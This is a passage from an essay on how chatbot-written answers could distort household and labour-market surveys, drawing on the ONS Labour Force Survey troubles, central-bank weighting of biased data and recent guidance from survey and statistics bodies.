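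As a stopgap, the ONS updated its last trusted estimates using payroll tax data and the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. For example, if the last good survey had found 1.40 million people unemployed and the number of claimants had then risen by 1%, the new estimate would be about 1.41 million. Reuters' *UK statistics office to publish adjusted version of jobless rate* describes the result as experimental.

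The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, complained that the poor data would hamper the Bank of England's interest rate decisions, according to FE News' *October Labour Market 2023* (2023). In its policy statement that November, the Bank said it was considering a wide range of labour market data rather than a single indicator. It cited falling vacancies, surveys of how hard firms found it to recruit, and reports from its regional agents, who talk to companies. So the Bank made up for a failed household survey partly with surveys and interviews of firms, which have their own response problems. These sources could probably show the direction of the economy, but nobody could tell the level of employment. In *Flying blind* (2023), the Resolution Foundation judged that vacancies, pay and the suspended survey all pointed to a cooling jobs market.

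Three years later the ONS has a better idea of how far off its estimates were. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes research that linked survey replies to payroll records and reweighted the survey to match them. The new weights lower the estimated employment rate at the height of the pandemic and raise it from 2022 to 2024. For early 2024 the increase is 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a third of a million people. The new weights also produce a smaller rise in the number of people neither working nor looking for work, which was a major political worry at the time. The unemployment rate changes much less. McKeown and Ayoubkhani call the research a proof of concept and have not revised the official figures.

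Repairing the survey made employment appear to grow faster than it did. The ONS sent interviewers back to people's doors, enlarged the sample and offered bigger incentives. More people replied, and a larger share of them had jobs. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that, over the year to the three months ending in August 2026, the number of employees rose by 314,000 in the survey but fell by 92,000 in the payroll data. The ONS tells users to rely on the payroll data for changes in employment.

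The same would happen to an expectation survey that suddenly removed its AI answers. In the earlier illustration, a 5% share of chatbot answers lowered the median forecast from 3.9% to 3.64%. A survey body that removed them all in one month would publish a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point, although no household had changed its forecast. Publishing the figures with and without the suspect answers for a year or so would avoid this at very little cost.

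The Labour Force Survey is still not back to normal. Its response rate was 23.4% in the second quarter of 2026, down 2.1 points from the quarter before. The ONS filled in 18,563 of that quarter's 81,193 records, or 23%, from what the same people had said earlier. This assumes that nothing has changed, which is the assumption most language models failed to beat in *HouseholdBench*. In both cases it works because most people's circumstances stay the same from one quarter to the next, and it works less well in a downturn, when more of them change. Official statistics therefore already include answers that nobody gave that quarter, and the ONS publishes how many there are.

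The ONS planned to replace the survey with a new version in March 2024 and now aims for 2027. In November 2026, the Labour MP Curtis pointed out in *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that the unemployment rate had fallen to 4.6% while benefit claims rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000. Curtis adds that ministers also sometimes get the blame for a rise in unemployment that may not have happened.

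### Weighing a survey that leans one way

Economists have a standard method for using a noisy figure. Let m be the bank's best guess from everything except the survey, with a typical error of τ, and let the survey report s, with a typical error of σ. If the errors are random and unrelated, the best estimate is

m + w × (s − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the other evidence suggests that households expect 3.0%, give or take 0.3 points, and the survey reports 3.6%, give or take 0.15, the survey's weight w is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.48%. If the survey's error doubles to 0.3 points, its weight falls to 0.5 and the estimate to 3.3%. The bank still learns something from the survey but reacts less to it. For June 2022, giving equal weight to May's 3.0% and the preliminary 3.3% would have produced 3.15%, close to the final figure.

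This method fails when the survey's errors all point the same way. If households expect inflation of 4.0% on average, and 15% of the answers come from models that repeat the central bank's 2% target, the survey average is 3.7%. The 15% share is for illustration and is far above anything the current evidence suggests for official surveys. Market prices and professional forecasts are usually closer to the target than household expectations are, so this example assumes that the other evidence points to 2.5%.

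| Weight on the survey | Bank's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.70% | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | 3.46% | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.10% | −0.90 |
| 0 | 2.50% | −1.50 |

Giving the survey less weight makes the estimate worse here, although it is the right response to random noise. The truth lies outside the range between the survey and the bank's other evidence, so no weight between 0 and 1 gives the right answer. The bank would need a weight of 1.25, which would put its estimate further from the other evidence than the survey is, and officials are unlikely to do that with a survey they have come to distrust.

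A better approach is to keep the survey's weight and make its margin of error lopsided. If AI answers make up between 0% and 15% of the sample and are all 2%, officials would read a published 3.7% as a true figure of 3.7% to 4.0%.

A bank can therefore trust a rise in inflation expectations more than a fall. Michigan's one-year figure rose from 3.4% in February 2026 to 4.8% in May. Chatbots that repeat the target would have made that rise look smaller, so they can't explain it. But a growing share of AI answers could produce all of a gradual fall from 3.9% to 3.4% over two years. Reassuring results therefore need more checking than alarming ones, which is probably the reverse of what most institutions would do unprompted. The rule doesn't hold when expectations are below the target, because the bias then runs upwards, or when an attacker plants answers, which can push the figure either way.

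The bias can also delay an alarm. If a tenth of the answers in early June 2022 had been 2%, and the published figure behaved like an average, the reading of 3.3% would have been

0.9 × 3.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.17%.

That is barely above the 2.9% to 3.1% range of the previous ten months. A calmer reading would have done no harm that June, since the final figure was 3.1%. But if the rise had been real, the Fed would have learned of it later, and its officials were worried about the consequences of learning too late.

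### When the bank hears itself

Central banks publicize their targets by publishing forecasts, holding press conferences and reporting that long-run expectations are steady. Newspapers repeat this along with the latest survey results. AI companies train models on this text, and many chatbots can look up the newest figures. When a respondent copies a chatbot's answer into an expectation survey, the survey records some of the bank's own message as a household's opinion. The bank may then cite the survey as proof that the public believes in the target, and that statement becomes training text for the next model.

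A small calculation shows when this matters. Let x be what people really expect on average, F the bank's target, and e the AI share. Suppose each AI answer is a mix of the target and last month's published figure, with a share a coming from the target. The survey's figure this month is

sₜ = (1 − e) × x + e × [a × F + (1 − a) × sₜ₋₁].

In this example, human answers average 4% (x), the target is 2% (F), and models supply 10% of the answers (e), giving equal weight to past surveys and the target (a = ½). The survey figure settles at about 3.9%, compared with 3.8% if the models simply repeated the target. Copying old surveys does less harm than copying the target because old surveys consist mostly of human answers. The effect of copying them is small when nine-tenths of the answers are still human.

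In a fully synthetic sample, e is 100% and the term containing x disappears. If the last human survey reported 4%, the figure goes to 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25%, and within a few months it is close to the bank's own 2% target, whatever households think.

Real models are less closed off than this, because they also take in text about prices. They may overreact to price news as easily as they repeat what the central bank says. GPT-3.5 Turbo overreacted to British price figures in a test by Anesti and colleagues. The best evidence that models repeat the bank is Dalloul and Pfeifer's unlearning experiment, which restored much of the missing disagreement among AI respondents. Nobody appears to have traced the whole loop in a real survey.

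The loop is harmless when people believe what a chatbot tells them and act on it, because the bank's communication has then worked. The survey form can't distinguish these people from those who typed 2% to finish quickly, but data on their later wage claims and spending could.

Johnson and Williams want official figures to be easy for machines to read correctly, because people increasingly get statistics from chatbots, which often leave out the caveats and sometimes invent numbers. Some US agencies, including the Census Bureau, have begun building connections that let AI tools query their data directly. This should make chatbots more accurate, and on balance it is surely worth doing. But if chatbots get better at quoting official figures, survey answers copied from them will more closely match what the government has already published.

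Leek, in *The quiet collapse of surveys*, describes a related feedback loop in public services. If AI answers hide the needs of vulnerable groups, an agency may direct both its money and its next round of interviews elsewhere, making it even less likely to notice the mistake. Leek offers no data for this, but it is plausible wherever an agency uses old results to plan a new sample.

### What other sources can replace

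If surveys of expectations become less reliable, a central bank can turn to data that do not come from survey responses, though none of these sources measures quite the same thing as the surveys.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based inflation measures | The difference in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds | The views of anyone who doesn't trade bonds |
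| Professional forecasts | What economists predict | What the public believes |
| Payroll tax records | Employees and their pay | The self-employed, and whether people without jobs want one |
| Benefit claims | People who claim | Jobless people who don't claim |
| Payment records | What people bought | Why they bought it, and what they plan to buy next |

Market-based measures of expected inflation are quick, and faking them would cost a great deal of money. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.0% and an inflation-protected one yields 1.6%, the difference is 2.4 points. But if 0.3 of those points compensate investors for the risk that inflation surprises them, they expect inflation of only 2.1%. The difference also shifts when one kind of bond becomes harder to trade, and investors told the Fed in June 2022 that large trades were having an unusually strong effect on prices.

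The surveys also influence market prices. Pickert reports that US government bonds recovered their earlier losses on the day Michigan published its final June figures. Traders also follow the central bank's statements at least as closely as chatbots repeat them, so the echo problem is older than AI and would remain if policymakers relied on markets instead of surveys.

In 2022, market measures correctly indicated that inflation would fall notably in the following quarters. But a good forecast of inflation doesn't show what workers and shopkeepers believe, and their beliefs are what affect wages and prices. The two can differ for a long time. In *The Role of Inflation Expectations in Monetary Policymaking* (2022), a speech given two weeks after the June decision, Loretta Mester, then president of the Cleveland Fed, noted that expectations in Japan had run well above actual inflation for years.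 She advised looking at many indicators, but admitted that they often give no clear signal.

For facts about the present, government records are the strongest substitute for surveys. Employers report pay to the tax office because the law requires it, so AI respondents cannot enter the data. Some countries use such records much more than Britain does. *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman, 2025), a paper by staff of twelve statistical bodies, notes that the Nordic countries and the Netherlands produce census figures from population registers, often more than ten times as efficiently as a traditional census. However, records collected for another purpose still have to be reconciled with survey definitions. McKeown and Ayoubkhani had to match individual people because the tax office and the survey define an employee differently. When they allowed for this, the survey's bias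 looked smaller than the Resolution Foundation had estimated.

Even perfect records would leave gaps. Under the standard international definition, a person without a job counts as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, and only the person knows that. No register records the raise a worker plans to ask for or the price a café owner intends to charge in spring. In June 2022, market prices could show that investors expected lower inflation, but only interviews could show that some households expected it because they feared a recession. The reason matters to a central bank because people who expect low inflation out of trust in the bank will probably keep spending, while those who fear for their jobs may not.

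Records are most useful alongside surveys. Payroll data exposed the fault in the Labour Force Survey, and payment data could similarly be used to check surveys of expectations, by showing whether people who say they will spend more go on to do so. If people's answers became a worse guide to their spending over several years, a rising share of AI answers would be one possible reason.

### Rules and plans so far

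The most detailed guidance comes from a task force commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers. The task force includes staff of Gallup, Pew, the University of Michigan and the Census Bureau. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), ranks the uses of AI by risk and puts synthetic respondents at the top. The task force considers them reasonable for testing questionnaires, for pilot work and for exploring where problems might lie, provided that researchers label them clearly. It prefers the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic sample" because nobody has been sampled.

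The report's checklist has two levels. Every survey that uses AI should disclose

- the tasks for which it used AI,
- the number of human respondents,
- how it validated the results and what people oversaw.

A second level calls for fuller documentation when others need to reproduce or audit the work. The report warns that good performance on one task doesn't carry over to another, and that good past performance doesn't guarantee good results in the future. Both warnings apply directly to monthly surveys.

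The number of human respondents is the most useful item on the list. A company that interviews 200 people and generates 800 more responses would have to report 200. But the item is reliable only if the survey body knows the number. If 50 of the 1,000 respondents in an ordinary survey are undetected AI agents, the survey body will report 1,000 in good faith when the correct number is 950. When respondents secretly use AI, Rothschild and colleagues recommend instructions and disclosure for light help, and detection and controls for deceptive use. The checklist could also include an estimate of how many replies looked suspicious and an account of what the survey body did with them.

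The report also sets no pass mark for its four criteria (validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability), leaving the benchmarks to each study. That is defensible, because a central bank needs more accuracy than a toothpaste company, but it means a central bank would have to set its own benchmarks.

Statistical agencies have mostly thought about AI as a tool for their own staff. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports work by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), with a co-author from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In a survey of 37 national and four international bodies, all but 5% were using or testing AI. Some 46% were using or testing it to process data and 39% to analyse it. The other main uses were writing code, communicating results and helping people find data. The Australian Bureau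 of Statistics used a language model to draft updates to its list of occupations, potentially saving more than 1,600 hours of work, and had people review the drafts.

None of these uses replaces respondents, though filling in missing values with generative AI, which some offices are testing, comes close. The Labour Force Survey fills gaps with a person's own earlier answers, so the source of each value is clear. A model's guess is harder to trace, and Choi and colleagues list poor traceability among the main risks. Official statisticians also use "synthetic data" to mean artificial records that let them share a dataset without exposing the real people in it, so an agency that announces a synthetic data project is usually protecting privacy rather than planning to stop interviews.

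In *AI Threats to Official Statistics* (July 2026), Johnson and Williams come closest to treating respondents' use of AI as a threat to official figures. They argue that each of the usual remedies for falling response rates now has a drawback. Paying people attracts those who would have a model answer so they can collect the money, and legal compulsion brings in those who want to be left alone. AI has also made the first contact harder, because people who receive many automated calls and messages have more reason to doubt that a survey request is genuine. Most US federal surveys are voluntary, and the agencies are moving them online.

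For this last problem, Johnson and Williams suggest consistent, recognisable branding that conveys permanence, as courthouses and banknotes do. This could matter more than another detection tool, since a high response rate leaves less room for AI agents to change a survey's result. They don't propose a way to count AI answers or a threshold at which an agency should act. The ONS had no published threshold for AI in 2023 either, and it suspended its estimates because staff judged the data too poor to publish. An agency can make that judgement when a sample has visibly shrunk, but AI answers would make a sample look larger and healthier, so the damage may go unnoticed for a long time.

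### Has anyone replaced a panel?

No central bank or statistical agency appears to have replaced a household or business panel with a synthetic sample, or to have formally ruled out doing so. The Bank of England simulated its Inflation Attitudes Survey in a research paper, but it still surveys people.

The European Central Bank has gone furthest in bringing AI into a working survey without replacing the human respondents. Each quarter its economists hold video interviews with about 70 large companies. Freier, Melemenidis and Morris (2026) explain in *Using AI to transform the ECB's Corporate Telephone Survey* that software now transcribes the interviews and a language model drafts the summaries, which economists check. This saved at least 31 hours in the January 2026 round. If a company refuses transcription, the ECB interviews it the old way.

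The team is also testing a model that scores each interview from −2 (an extreme decrease) to +2 (an extreme increase) in steps of 0.5. Across 136 interviews, the model's scores differed from the economists' by less than half a point on average, which is good for a single interview, and the errors centred on zero. It matters more whether the errors still centre on zero when the economy turns, since a model that is slow to register bad news would misread all 70 companies in the same direction. The test covers interviews from October 2024 to October 2025.

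Statistical agencies with shrinking budgets will keep considering synthetic panels because simulating 200 households costs a few dollars, while a single interview recruited by letter costs many times more. An agency could settle much of the matter in advance by publishing which questions it would use simulated answers for, how many new human interviews it would check them against, and how large an error would make it stop. The ONS had to devise its substitute for the Labour Force Survey within weeks, after the survey had already failed.
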